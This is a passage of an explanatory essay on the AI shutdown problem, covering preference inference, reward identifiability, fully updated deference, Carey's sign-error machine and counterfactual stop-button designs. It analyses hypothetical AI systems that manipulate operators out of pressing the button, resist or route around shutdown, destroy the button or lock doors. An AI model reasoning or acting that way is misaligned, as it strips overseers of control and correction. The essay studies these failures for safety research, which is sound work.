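If the shortest pair took a million bits and the extra lines took 500, each strange pair would take at most 1,000,500 bits, whichever pair is the shortest. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the strange pairs either, though for the second and third pairs this result requires a planner that can read the reward function's code.

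A similar argument applies to the operator who does the opposite of what serves her. If we reverse every reward in the correct reward function and also make the correct planner reverse each reward it receives, the two reversals cancel and the policy stays the same. The new pair of planner and reward function is about as simple as the correct pair, since it adds only two minus signs.

This shows only that the strange pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair. The correct pair might still be the simplest, in which case a strict version of Occam's razor would select it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't the simplest. They argue that a correct account of a person has to specify exactly how large each of her biases is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect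 seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account would have to include that difference. They add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that centuries of work haven't produced a simple way to tell.

These considerations make it likely that the correct pair of goals and planning method is complex, but they don't show that any other pair is simpler. Human behaviour is complex too, and if people really do pursue goals through flawed planning, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain both the goals and the flaws. The strange pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that program. A physicist could also "explain" the history of the universe with a single law that lists everything that happens, so the same argument seems to make Occam's razor useless in physics, which nobody believes.

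A physicist choosing between two theories with identical predictions can use either of them to predict. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, no data will ever change the relative probability of two such theories, so that probability doesn't matter for prediction. But it matters a great deal for a machine built to satisfy the preferences it infers, because "she wants it off" and "she wants it on and always defeats herself" require opposite responses. The objection to the conjecture doesn't help choose between these two explanations, because they are about equally simple even if the conjecture is false.

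### An agent with three buttons

In a post for a series on learning human values, Armstrong gives an example that may seem less artificial than the anti-rational operator, with several plausible explanations for the behaviour. An agent can press two buttons, *B*₀ and *B*₁, and somebody outside can press a third, *X*. The agent presses *B*₀ every turn until the outsider presses *X*, then switches to *B*₁. If the outsider presses *X* again, the agent switches back. After many turns, the agent shuts off.

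The agent's behaviour fits three accounts of what it wants. It may want to press *B*₀, in which case *X* overrides its wishes, like brain surgery on an unwilling patient. It may want to press *B*₁, in which case *X* frees it from some constraint, such as a tiresome social obligation. Or it may always do what it wants, and *X* changes which button it enjoys pressing. Armstrong has given us the agent's entire program, so there is nothing more to learn about its behaviour that could decide between these accounts. One reader proposed checking whether pressing *X* harms the agent's evolutionary fitness, but this assumes that an agent wants whatever helps it to survive and reproduce, which we can't learn from its program.

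A shutdown system can be in the outsider's position. Suppose an operator used to press the button at every alarm, but after a long conversation with the system she lets it run. The conversation may have manipulated her, cured her of a needless fear, or changed what she values. The system has some incentive to favour the last interpretation. Suppose it can obtain 50 units of reward for her if it leaves her alone. If it manipulates her into wanting something very easy to provide, it will obtain 100 if she now really wants that, and 49 if her old preferences still count. Even if it thinks there is only a 5% chance that the new preferences are the real ones, manipulating her is worth

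0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 49 = 51.55,

which is more than 50. Armstrong and Mindermann derive the general form of this calculation, and give the everyday example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they love the products.

### When the observer knows how she plans

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids these problems by assuming that the observer knows the planner, for example that the person is noisily rational. Even then, the person's reward function may not be identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions don't determine it uniquely. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function, even with an unlimited supply of each.

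Suppose the shutdown button is across the room from the operator's desk. She cares about the future, but each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, which gives a discount rate of 0.9. Staying at her desk is worth 0. Two reward functions assign these values to everything else she can do:

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Walk from the desk to the button | 0 | +18 |
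| Wait at the button for one step | 0 | −2 |
| Walk back to the desk | 0 | −20 |
| Press the button | +10 | −10 |

She behaves the same way under both reward functions, even if she is noisily rational. Under the first she wants a shutdown, while under the second she seems to love walking to the button and hate pressing it. Yet walking over and pressing is worth 9 under both (0 + 0.9 × 10 under the first, and 18 + 0.9 × (−10) under the second). Once she is at the button, pressing beats waiting there forever by 10 points under both (10 against 0, and −10 against −20). All her other comparisons match too.

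The second function comes from the first by potential shaping. Choose any number Φ for each state, and let

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state),

where γ is the discount rate. In the example, Φ is 20 at the button and 0 everywhere else. As long as a machine uses the whole reward function, the ambiguity does no harm here, because both versions recommend the same actions. An observer goes wrong only by looking at the −10 on its own. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also stresses that it is often unnecessary to know the reward function uniquely.

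Another kind of ambiguity becomes harmful when circumstances change. Suppose the button works only 90% of the time. One person gets 10 from a successful press and 0 from a failed one, so she expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 from pressing. Another gets −10 from a successful press and +180 from a failed one, so she expects −9 + 18 = 9 and presses just as often. If engineers repair the button, a press is worth +10 to the first person and −10 to the second. A machine that had learned the second reward function for the first person would then treat a press as bad for her when it is good.

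Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If two environments respond differently to enough of a person's actions, a reward function learned in one may be almost unconstrained in the other. Their result assumes that a reward can depend on the outcome of an action, as it does in the example. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) reports that researchers have also encountered the problem when trying to use a learned reward function in a new environment.

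Asking people to compare outcomes, instead of watching them act, can help. It helps more if they sometimes err, because their errors can show how strong their preferences are. Someone who never errs and prefers a shutdown chooses it every time, whether it is worth 2 points more to her or 200. If she is noisily rational with β = 1 and chooses it 88% of the time, it must be worth about 2 points more to her. This works only if her errors follow the assumed formula precisely and the observer has a great many of her answers.

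Comparisons can also leave out information that a shutdown system needs. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) analyses a standard method in which people compare short clips of behaviour, and the model assumes that they judge each clip by its total reward. If the clips are equally long, adding 1 point to every step does not change the comparison, but it can change whether a person wants a task to continue or to end. For example, an operator should stop a running system if each step is worth −0.5 to her, but let it run if each step is worth +0.5.

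A person may also be unable to see what she is judging. Suppose the screen goes dark both when the system has stopped and when it is only pretending to have stopped, and the operator thinks the two equally likely. If a real stop is worth +10 to her and a fake one −10, a dark screen is worth 0 on average. It would still be worth 0 if the two values were reversed, so the system can't learn from her opinion of dark screens whether she wants a real stop or a fake one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) similarly proves that, in a case with three possible actions, some reward functions consistent with the person's feedback rank an action highest even if it is truly the worst.

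### When the human model is slightly wrong

Real people don't fit any of the standard models exactly, so it matters how much error a model can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates none. With unlimited data, the noisily rational model still recovers the best actions as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever the pattern of her errors. An operator who sometimes slips meets this condition, but one who nearly always presses the button during false alarms doesn't, because her most frequent action in that situation is the wrong one. If the machine also needs to rank every policy correctly, the only error the model tolerates is a wrong value of β.

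None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate. Suppose the observer in the example assumes a rate of 0.9 and chooses the second reward function, but the operator's real rate is 0.5. At that rate, waiting at the button forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.5) = −4, and pressing is worth −10. A machine that used the second reward function with her real rate would conclude that she should never press the button. Under the first reward function, pressing is best at both rates, but her behaviour gave the observer no reason to choose that function. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily and often can't work it out afterwards. People may not even have a constant rate, a possibility that *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines.

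These theorems require the inferred reward function to recommend exactly the right actions, so they don't show how much damage a small mistake in the model does. The 2022 paper suggested that a nearly correct discount rate would usually do only a little damage, but left the question open. Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and concluded that very mild mistakes in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their result doesn't establish how often this happens with real people.

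### Assumptions about when people act well

Armstrong and Mindermann think that inferring preferences may still be possible, but that it requires "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation can't supply these assumptions. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested assuming that people are much better than chance at getting what they want. This excludes the operator who always defeats herself, but not the greedy planner, which is perfect at getting its peculiar reward. The reader therefore also suggested that the reward function should be simple on its own, but warned that this tends to pick out simple intermediate goals. For example, a machine might conclude that an operator who presses the button at every alarm just wants quiet.

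Another reader argued that one example was enough to reject the anti-rational explanation. That morning he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but said that a vast number of others remain, and that anyone who supplies enough examples to exclude them all has in effect written the right answer by hand. The reader wasn't persuaded, because he thought a few tests might rule out far more of the dangerous reward functions than of the useful ones.

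The assumption that people do better than chance could also be false where it matters most. In the same discussion, a commenter imagined that human actions, through effects nobody yet understands, make a dystopian future more likely than random actions would. A machine that relied on the assumption would then infer that people want the dystopia.

We can interpret the press of a shutdown button by assuming that people who press it on purpose usually want the system to stop, which is a much smaller assumption than a theory of everything people want. It is enough to reject the readings that the operator is acting against their own goals or pressed the button by reflex, but it doesn't help determine whether they wanted only a pause or were responding to a false alarm.

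### More kinds of evidence

Watching a person in several environments helps with the milder ambiguities. Once engineers repair the unreliable button, the two people behave differently, because only the first still presses it. Skalse and colleagues show that combining sources of data reduces ambiguity when each source resolves something the other leaves open. They recommend using several environments because most sources leave similar questions open within a single one. This tells us more about someone whose planner we know, but it can't separate a planner from a reward function, because the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already includes what the person would do in every situation.

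An observer can also look for behaviour that makes no sense under any plausible preference. One of Armstrong's readers imagines someone who swaps an *A* and an *E* for a *B*, the *B* for a *C*, and the *C* for an *A*, which leaves her with one *E* fewer. She then gives up an *A* for ten *E*s, so she evidently values *E*s. The observer might infer that she neglects small losses or is too eager to trade. The reader admits that this inference assumes she doesn't enjoy trading for its own sake.

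Researchers can try to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them by hand. Rohin Shah and colleagues did this in 2019, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their work as a promising first attempt. The learned planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit a person who errs systematically. This adds the assumption that real people are not too far from noisily rational. Shah and colleagues also consider training on cases where the reward function is already known. In a control room, this might mean a drill in which the instructor has told the operator exactly what to achieve, so that anything else she does counts as a mistake. The instructor then supplies the knowledge of what she wants, and the method relies on her making the same mistakes in a real emergency.

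Asking her why she pressed the button does not settle what she wants by itself, because speaking is also behaviour. She may say "I pressed it because I wanted the system off", but a person who always does the opposite of what serves her would say the same thing. Her answer helps only if we assume that people usually know what they want and say so truthfully. This assumption is reasonable and much more specific than general rationality, but it sometimes fails. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

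Looking inside a person's head might provide evidence that her actions don't. In another example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to trust that a variable called "cards" represents the cards, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

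The last reply returns to simplicity. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result is false in some languages. One could invent a language in which the correct account of a person is "0" and every other account is extremely long. A less contrived language might have built-in terms for things people notice in one another, such as fear, habit, threats and honest mistakes. In that language, "she was afraid of a fire" would be a shorter explanation of a button press than "she wanted a fire and always acts against her own interests".

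This is a better use of Occam's razor than counting the lines of a bare program, but the result now depends heavily on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge each other's preferences and irrationality, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A language of human concepts would contain those assumptions, but it would also contain people's disagreements. In a study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and one of Armstrong's readers suspects that we understand each other as well as we do only because we mostly deal with people like ourselves. A machine that used one group's concepts would therefore interpret a press of the button more reliably when it came from a member of that group than from an outsider.

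## Whether a button press is evidence or an order

A taxi passenger who says "stop here" gives the driver information about where she wants to get out and also tells him to stop. If he thinks the next corner would suit her better, he can say so, but he isn't supposed to weigh her words against everything else he knows about her and drive on.

The press of a shutdown button can be read in the same two ways. If it is evidence, it changes the system's estimate of what the operator wants, and other evidence can outweigh it. If it is an order, the system must stop regardless of that estimate. The system should usually do the same thing under both readings. In the earlier off-switch example, however, a machine that assumed the operator errs 20% of the time still estimated its plan's value at about +0.46 after she pressed the button. That machine should carry on if the press is only evidence but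 stop if it is an order.

### Bets, waves and apples

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people often use words to do something instead of describing something. In the right circumstances, saying "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes the bet rather than reporting it. Austin called such utterances performatives, and noted that people can do many of the same things without words, for instance by putting a coin into a betting machine.

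A performative can go wrong, even though it is neither true nor false. If a stranger smashes a bottle against a ship and announces a name, the ship still has no name, because nobody appointed him to name it. Austin calls this a misfire. But a person who promises without meaning to keep her word has still promised. Hippolytus, in the Greek play, pleads that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not, and Austin remarks that the same plea would excuse bigamists and people who don't pay their bets.

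An operator who presses the shutdown button because the manual requires it has ordered a shutdown, even if she privately wants the system to run. Her private wish does not cancel the order, so it does not excuse the system for continuing to run. If somebody has cut the button's wire, her press is as good a sign of her wishes as it would be with the wire intact, but no order reaches the system.

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) asks what it takes for a person to mean something by an act. Spots can mean measles, but nobody means anything by them, and if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean it. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted. Grice's explanation is roughly that the conductor intends to produce an effect in his audience by getting them to recognise that intention. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving,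 but only waving depends on the driver seeing that the policeman wants him to stop.

A shutdown button that cuts the power stops the machine however the machine interprets the press. If the button only sends a signal, like a policeman waving at a driver to stop, the machine will stop only if it treats the signal as a reason to.

Grice also separates what a person means from what she hopes will follow. An operator who presses "off" because she believes there is a fire means "stop". Her hope of saving the building is not part of the message, which is the same even if there is no fire. An order is therefore easier to interpret than a preference, because the system has to establish only that she pressed the button and meant the system to stop, not how she ranks the possible outcomes.

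A purchase can also be read in both ways. A shopper who pays for four apples and three pears gives evidence of her tastes and also makes a contract. The stallholder owes her the fruit even if she is buying it for a neighbour or regrets the purchase. A kick in football is normally neither an agreement nor a message, and a player who shoots hopes the goalkeeper won't recognise her intention in time. There are exceptions, such as kicking the ball out of play so that an injured opponent can get treatment. The closest thing in football to a shutdown order is the referee's whistle, which stops play even if the referee was wrong about the foul.

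### A machine that expects to learn enough

A machine that obeys a button press only because the press is informative may lose its reason to obey. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains the problem and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, works on assistance games.

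In Alexander's example, a machine thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and considers the other two theories equally likely. Suppose it scores 1 for making only what people want and 0 for making only the other product. Let *h* be the score it expects if people switch it off and pursue their goals themselves, and *c* the score it would lose by finding out which theory is right.

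| What the machine does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guesses between red paperclips and yellow staples | 0.5 |
| Makes half of each | 0.5 |
| Lets people switch it off | *h* |
| Resists, finds out what they want, then makes it | 1 − *c* |

Without the last row, the machine should accept shutdown whenever *h* is above 0.5. With a thousand equally likely theories, a guess would be worth only 0.001, so almost any confidence in people would be enough for the machine to accept. This is the argument for making machines uncertain. The last row greatly weakens that argument, because the machine should now accept shutdown only if *h* is above 1 − *c*, and *c* may be close to zero if it can ask for the answer. The machine has a reason to resist today even if it doesn't expect to learn the answer until next month.

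Resisting shutdown would do people little harm if the machine were certain to end up with the right values. Alexander calls such a system a sovereign, an AI so good that nobody would want to stop it. Resistance is dangerous when the machine's way of learning is flawed. In Alexander's parody of the argument, a machine's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks which colour that is, is told "red", and has no further use for people. No answer about colour could have corrected its goal of making paperclips.

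MIRI complained that nobody knows how to make an AI play an assistance game. In one of several replies, Russell said this was true only of systems based on deep learning, and Alexander adds that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. Yudkowsky granted that people can train some systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, but maintained that nobody can make such a system pursue actual paperclips rather than a webcam image of them.

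Russell also rejected the objection that learning human values only moves the difficulty to writing the rules for learning them. He said that a person asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number has made real progress once they write down a correct algorithm. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but he didn't agree that it helps with shutdown. He argued that a perfect rule would produce a sovereign that people couldn't switch off. If the rule were flawed, people would be unable to switch off a machine that did the wrong thing.

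On shutdown itself, Russell replied with the off-switch game, in which an uncertain machine does best to ask first. He applied the same reasoning to a plan to keep observing. If observing might use up scarce resources or block a railway line, the machine can't be sure that people will allow it, so it should ask. He saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops looking for evidence when it expects to find nothing more that is useful, which can happen long before it is certain. He added that the machine can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance.

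Russell's reply works as long as people's answers track what the machine is trying to achieve. If the machine would still score a plan highly after taking account of their "no", it gains by not asking. Russell thought this could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to what people actually want. He added that if the designers had excluded the true values but included something 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit, probably far more than they could manage unaided. Yudkowsky expected that any rule people now know how to state would settle on something far from human values.

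Astral Codex Ten doesn't take a side, but says the central question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing would correct. The theorems on inverse reinforcement learning show that this is possible in principle, since a machine that assumes the wrong planner or discount rate can stay wrong even with unlimited data. They don't show how far from human values a real system would settle.

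### A plus sign where there should be a minus

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what the machines in "The Off-Switch Game" would do if they contained a programming error. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In Carey's supervision games, a person recommends a move at each step, and the machine treats her recommendation as evidence about her reward function.

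The machine must choose between two routes. The safe route is worth 1 to everybody. The risky route is worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half, and only the person knows which half she belongs to. Nine machines in ten score the routes correctly, but the tenth has a sign error in its formula and scores the −50 as +54. That machine doesn't account for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

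The risky route scores higher for everybody under the faulty formula, so the faulty machine takes it whatever the person recommends. One game in twenty therefore ends in a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Nobody can gain more than 2, so the average is negative no matter how well people choose their recommendations.

Carey then adds a shutdown button partway along the risky route, but the button makes no difference. The faulty machine calculates that continuing is better for everybody than stopping, so it can only interpret a shutdown instruction as one of the rare mistakes it expects people to make.

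If the machine is instead hard-coded to obey, the person can recommend the safe route and then, if the machine reaches the button, a shutdown. A sound machine follows the first recommendation and earns 1. A faulty one ignores it, reaches the button and stops, which is worth 0. The average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. With the same payoffs, people would be better off without a button if fewer than about 6% of machines were faulty. But Carey has a good reason to expect errors of some kind. No machine can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, so programmers have to use approximations, any of which can be wrong. A mistaken prior belief can cause the same trouble as the sign error, and an unsuitable discount rate can cause a similar problem.

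Checking the machine's model against the person's early orders, as Milli and colleagues suggested, catches some of these errors but not all. Suppose the machine can't distinguish two actions, "shut down" and something harmful, and performs the harmful one whenever it selects either. While the person is ordering shutdowns, the machine's predictions of her orders appear perfect, so it passes the check and then repeatedly does the harmful thing.

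Hard-coded obedience also has a weakness, because it leaves the machine's faulty goals in place. If the machine can get round the button, it will, and the average loss of 2.5 returns. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound machines shut down too, so nobody gains anything. Designers could instead make the reward equal to what the machine would have expected from continuing, but then small differences would decide its behaviour. It would accept the button if going round it left it slightly worse off, and avoid the button if it could reuse the parts for some small benefit.

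Carey concludes that the shutdown button should rely on as few assumptions as possible. A small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, would detect shutdown commands and override everything else. The system would have a slight incentive to keep this module even if its prior, its reward function or its list of actions were wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

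### Sending the instruction separately

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a dog that picks something up on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog's unconditional preference for eating it hasn't changed, but he also has a conditional preference for letting go if asked.

In December 2025, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon had built a similar idea into a mathematical model in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The person sends the machine a message containing her choices between tasks, from which the machine estimates her preferences, and an instruction to shut down or stay on. The machine must never block a shutdown she has asked for or cause one she hasn't, and its ranking of the tasks must not depend on the shutdown question. The paper proves that a machine can meet these requirements for all tasks only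 if the value it gives to shutting down depends on the instruction. A machine that learned a single fixed value from data that didn't record the instructions would favor whichever option she had chosen more often, so it would learn to resist shutdown if she had usually let it run.

An obvious design gives the machine a bonus for following the instruction. Suppose the bonus is 10 and each unfinished task is worth 8. With one task left, the machine obeys a shutdown instruction, since 10 is more than 8. With three tasks left it doesn't, since they are worth 24. A larger bonus fails once there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus causes a different problem. Infinity plus 8 is no larger than infinity plus 3, so a machine with permission to run can't tell which task is better.

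The paper's solution is a lexicographic utility, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The machine first compares its options by whether they follow the instruction and uses the tasks only to break ties, so no number of finished tasks can make up for one act of disobedience. (Mathematicians call scales of this kind "non-Archimedean".) Benavoli and his co-authors think shutdown suits absolute priority because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as an airline does by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. Giving "do not kill" the same priority might stop a robot from ever driving a car, since every journey carries some risk.

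The incomplete preferences in the title concern the person's choices between tasks. Suppose one task is safer and another is cheaper, and she hasn't settled how much safety is worth. If she must always pick one, she may pick the safer task on Monday and the cheaper one on Tuesday without making a mistake on either day. A machine that assumes she has a single scale will treat the reversal as an error. If it also fails to represent its own uncertainty, it will never defer to her. The remedy is to let her say that she can't rank the two. The paper finds the same fault in the usual training of language models, in which people compare pairs of answers and have to choose one.

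The shutdown instruction is reliable in this model partly by assumption. The model allows for random errors in the person's choices between tasks but not in the instruction, on the grounds that even a fallible person can understand something so simple. This leaves out accidental presses, such as when an elbow slips or the operator is looking for the light switch. The model also assumes that the machine knows which instruction it has received. If the machine had to infer this from a faint signal, its first priority would be to follow the more probable instruction. It would stop if there were a 51% chance that the person had pressed the button and keep running if there were a 49% chance, however much was at stake. The paper leaves open how to implement the scheme in a real system.

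### Would a rough model of people be enough?

Paul Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that a machine can have a stable reason to obey without a special instruction channel. This machine acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preferences about how it should behave. It turns off when she presses "off" because she prefers it to, and it would do so even if it learned nothing new about her goals from the press. Christiano says a machine doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press its off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them.

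Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that a machine that obeys only as a means to its overseer's long-term goals can become her adversary if its goals differ even slightly from hers, and he says that this can happen in assistance games too. They disagree about how hard it is to predict whether a given plan would mislead somebody. Yudkowsky suggested that this only seems easy to human beings. Christiano replied that it is fairly easy for any predictor, compared with inventing a misleading plan, and that smarter machines should get better at it.

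His machine still infers a preference, but for a general rule rather than a particular shutdown. The operator who mistook the button for a light switch did not want a shutdown on that occasion. But if someone had asked her beforehand, she might well have said that the system should stop even when she pressed the button by mistake, because she would rather lose an afternoon's work than let it decide which of her presses to count. A system that had learned this about her would treat her presses as orders because of its evidence about what she prefers.

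This is a plausible way to combine the two readings, though Christiano argues for it in his post without testing it. The prediction is easy in situations that resemble the machine's training. Christiano mostly sets aside unfamiliar situations. He considers adversarial training (practice on cases chosen to make the system fail) the most promising remedy for failures in them, and he grants that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against such failures. An emergency serious enough for somebody to reach for the button may well be unfamiliar. A small verified module would still work in such an emergency, provided the system hadn't found a way around it.

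### Which presses count

A system that treats every press as an order has to stop even when the button is bumped by an elbow or pressed by a four-year-old, an operator under threat or a burglar. Whether designers should accept this depends partly on how far they trust the system's own estimates. In the example with the 20% error rate, obeying the operator yields 0.12 less per plan than acting at once. But if the system has underestimated the harm of a bad plan, and its true value is −30 instead of −3, obeying yields 0.84 and acting at once yields −1.2, a difference of 2.04 in favour of obeying. Obeying every press is therefore the better policy if there is more than about one chance in 18 that the system has made this mistake.

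Designers can also limit which presses count as orders. Austin observes that "Go and pick up wood" is an order when a ship's captain says it to the crew, but not when one castaway says it to another on a desert island. He adds that people may treat an act as void if somebody did it by accident or under duress. Designers could write similar conditions into a shutdown system, so that only a deliberate, voluntary press by an authorised person counts as an order.

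Someone or something must then check the conditions. A simple module can require a key or a two-second press. This blocks children and most accidental bumps, but it also blocks an injured operator who can't turn the key and a visitor who is the only person to have noticed the danger. A key also can't detect a threat or a false alarm. Some designs respond to the operator's wish to press the button instead of the press itself. If the system does the checking, it again needs a model of the human, and it may dismiss a genuine order as a mistake, as Carey's faulty machine does.

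Limiting obedience to certain circumstances raises the same problem. Thorstad defines a version of the shutdown problem in which an agent must shut down on request if its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. This suits his purpose of assessing arguments about existential risk. But a designer who built that condition into a machine would need a way to tell when it applied, and the machine's own forecast would be least reliable in the cases where it was most needed.

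Contract law suggests a more practical arrangement. A contract signed under duress is voidable, which means it stands until the injured party sets it aside. A system could treat doubtful presses the same way, by stopping at once and leaving people to decide afterwards whether to restart it. The system wouldn't have to judge whether the operator was coerced, and the people who did would have more time and could ask her. This works well if stopping does little harm and can be reversed, but it works badly for an aircraft with no other pilot. Somebody would have to decide in advance what a safe stop is, and an intruder who reached the button could choose the worst moment to press it.

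## Designs that respond to the wish to press the button

An operator who wants to shut a system down may be unable to send a valid order because they are too injured to turn the key or because someone has cut the wire. A system that obeys only button presses will keep running in both cases, and it will stop if someone's elbow hits the button by accident. A system that responded to the operator's wish to press could get all three cases right, provided it could recognise the wish.

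In 2021, tailcalled proposed such a design in *Stop button*. The system chooses how to behave by maximising

U = B_s + V_f.

*B* is 1 if the button goes down and the system shuts off soon afterwards, say within a minute, and 0 otherwise. *V* is the score the designers had already chosen for the system's ordinary work. B_s is the value *B* would have if a human were trying to press the button, and V_f is the value *V* would have if no human were trying to press it.

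Both terms are counterfactuals. The system has a causal model of the world with a variable that stands for "a human wants to press the button". To calculate B_s, the system sets this variable to "yes", holds it there whatever else happens in the model, and works out the consequences. For V_f it does the same with "no". It then adds the two results, regardless of what the people around it actually want.

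Suppose an operator who tries to press the button succeeds 95% of the time, because she might trip on the way. With invented figures for the ordinary work, the system's options score as follows:

| What the system does | B_s | V_f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| Locks the button away | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Presses the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Talks the operator out of pressing | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1.73 |
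| Watches her and presses as soon as she wants to | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.78 |

The system gains nothing by locking the button away, because V_f is already calculated on the assumption that nobody will try to press it. If the system presses the button without being asked, it secures B_s but gives up V_f. Trying to persuade the operator is also useless, since in the first calculation she tries to press the button no matter what the system tells her, and in the second she never tries.

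The last option scores highest, and tailcalled accepts that the system would build elaborate equipment to monitor people for signs that they want to press the button. The design also gives the system a reason to keep people alive, because dead people can't show that they want to press it. At worst, it might keep them alive in conditions worse than death. If people came to trust the system so much that they were about to destroy the button, the system would have a reason to talk them out of it.

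The design does not make the system well behaved in other ways. The system assumes its conduct has no effect on whether people want to stop it, so the threat of shutdown gives it no reason to please them. *V* may also give it reasons to hide its faults, such as keeping control of money it needs for its work. To prevent this, tailcalled considers adding another counterfactual in which everybody trusts the system, but notes that trust is much more abstract than an attempt to press a button and may be harder to define.

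The commenter Charlie Steiner pointed out that the system might destroy the button once it was confident that people didn't really want to shut it down. It would then consider B_s irrelevant. In reply, tailcalled suggested scoring each action under each assumption separately, so that the system always prepares for both and never treats the question as settled. This may cause other problems, and tailcalled had not worked out the details.

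### Finding the wish in a model of a person

To set the variable "a human wants to press the button", the system must have something in its model that corresponds to it. For a system based on deep learning, tailcalled suggests two linked models, one that predicts the physical world and one that predicts what people do. They connect only at people's bodies. The physics model supplies what a person sees and hears as input to the person model, which returns the forces with which she moves her limbs. Designers can then change what the modeled person wants by replacing the person model and leaving the physics model alone.

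The split explains how the system could treat falls and forced presses as mistakes. If the operator falls onto the button, the physics model produces the press without the person model, so it can happen even when she doesn't want to press. The same is true if somebody grabs her hand and pushes it down. A threat is harder to classify because it reaches her as information and changes what she decides to do.

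| What happens | Which model produces the press | Does she want to press? |
|---|---|---|
| Her elbow slips | Physics | No |
| Somebody pushes her hand onto the button | Physics | No |
| Somebody threatens her | Person | Yes |
| She sees a false fire alarm | Person | Yes |
| She takes the button for a light switch | Person | Depends on the description |

The operator in the last row wants to press that switch but doesn't want to press the stop button, so the designers have to decide which description the variable uses. If it uses "that switch", the system will shut down when she only wants some light. If it uses "the stop button", the system has to work out what she thinks the button is.

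The cause of a wish doesn't matter in this design. In one of tailcalled's imagined cases, hostile aliens try to press the button themselves, and the system keeps them away from it because no human wants it pressed. The aliens then alter people's brains to make them want to press it. The system presses the button for them, and tailcalled's rule scores this outcome highly on both terms. The system would respond the same way to an operator who wants it off because an intruder has lied to her.

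Training would use simulated people. In each run, the operator starts out not wanting to press the button, and in some runs the designers swap her partway through for a version who does. They train the system to let itself be stopped in those runs and to pursue its ordinary goal in the others. Because the swap happens partway through, the system can't tell at the start which kind of run it is in.

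The simulated attempts have to look like real ones. If every simulated operator walked calmly to the desk and pressed the button with her right hand, the system might not recognise a real operator who shouted at a colleague to press it or threw a book at it. Tailcalled warns against requiring people to behave in a specific, unnatural way before the system lets them stop it. A replacement person model might easily generate unnatural behaviour, because it simulates a wish with nothing to explain it, which is unusual in real life.

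### Wishes that have causes

Nate Soares, whose 2015 paper gave the shutdown problem its usual form, objected that the system could detect a difference between training and the real world. In training, the designers decide whether the operator wants to press the button, so nothing the system does can affect that wish, but real operators want to stop a system because of something it has done.

Soares imagined a system that starts building a device to kill everyone because *V* happens to recommend it. The operators see this and rush to press the button. The system locks the doors, reasoning that it was trained to respect wishes imposed from outside, but these people have an ordinary reason to want it off.

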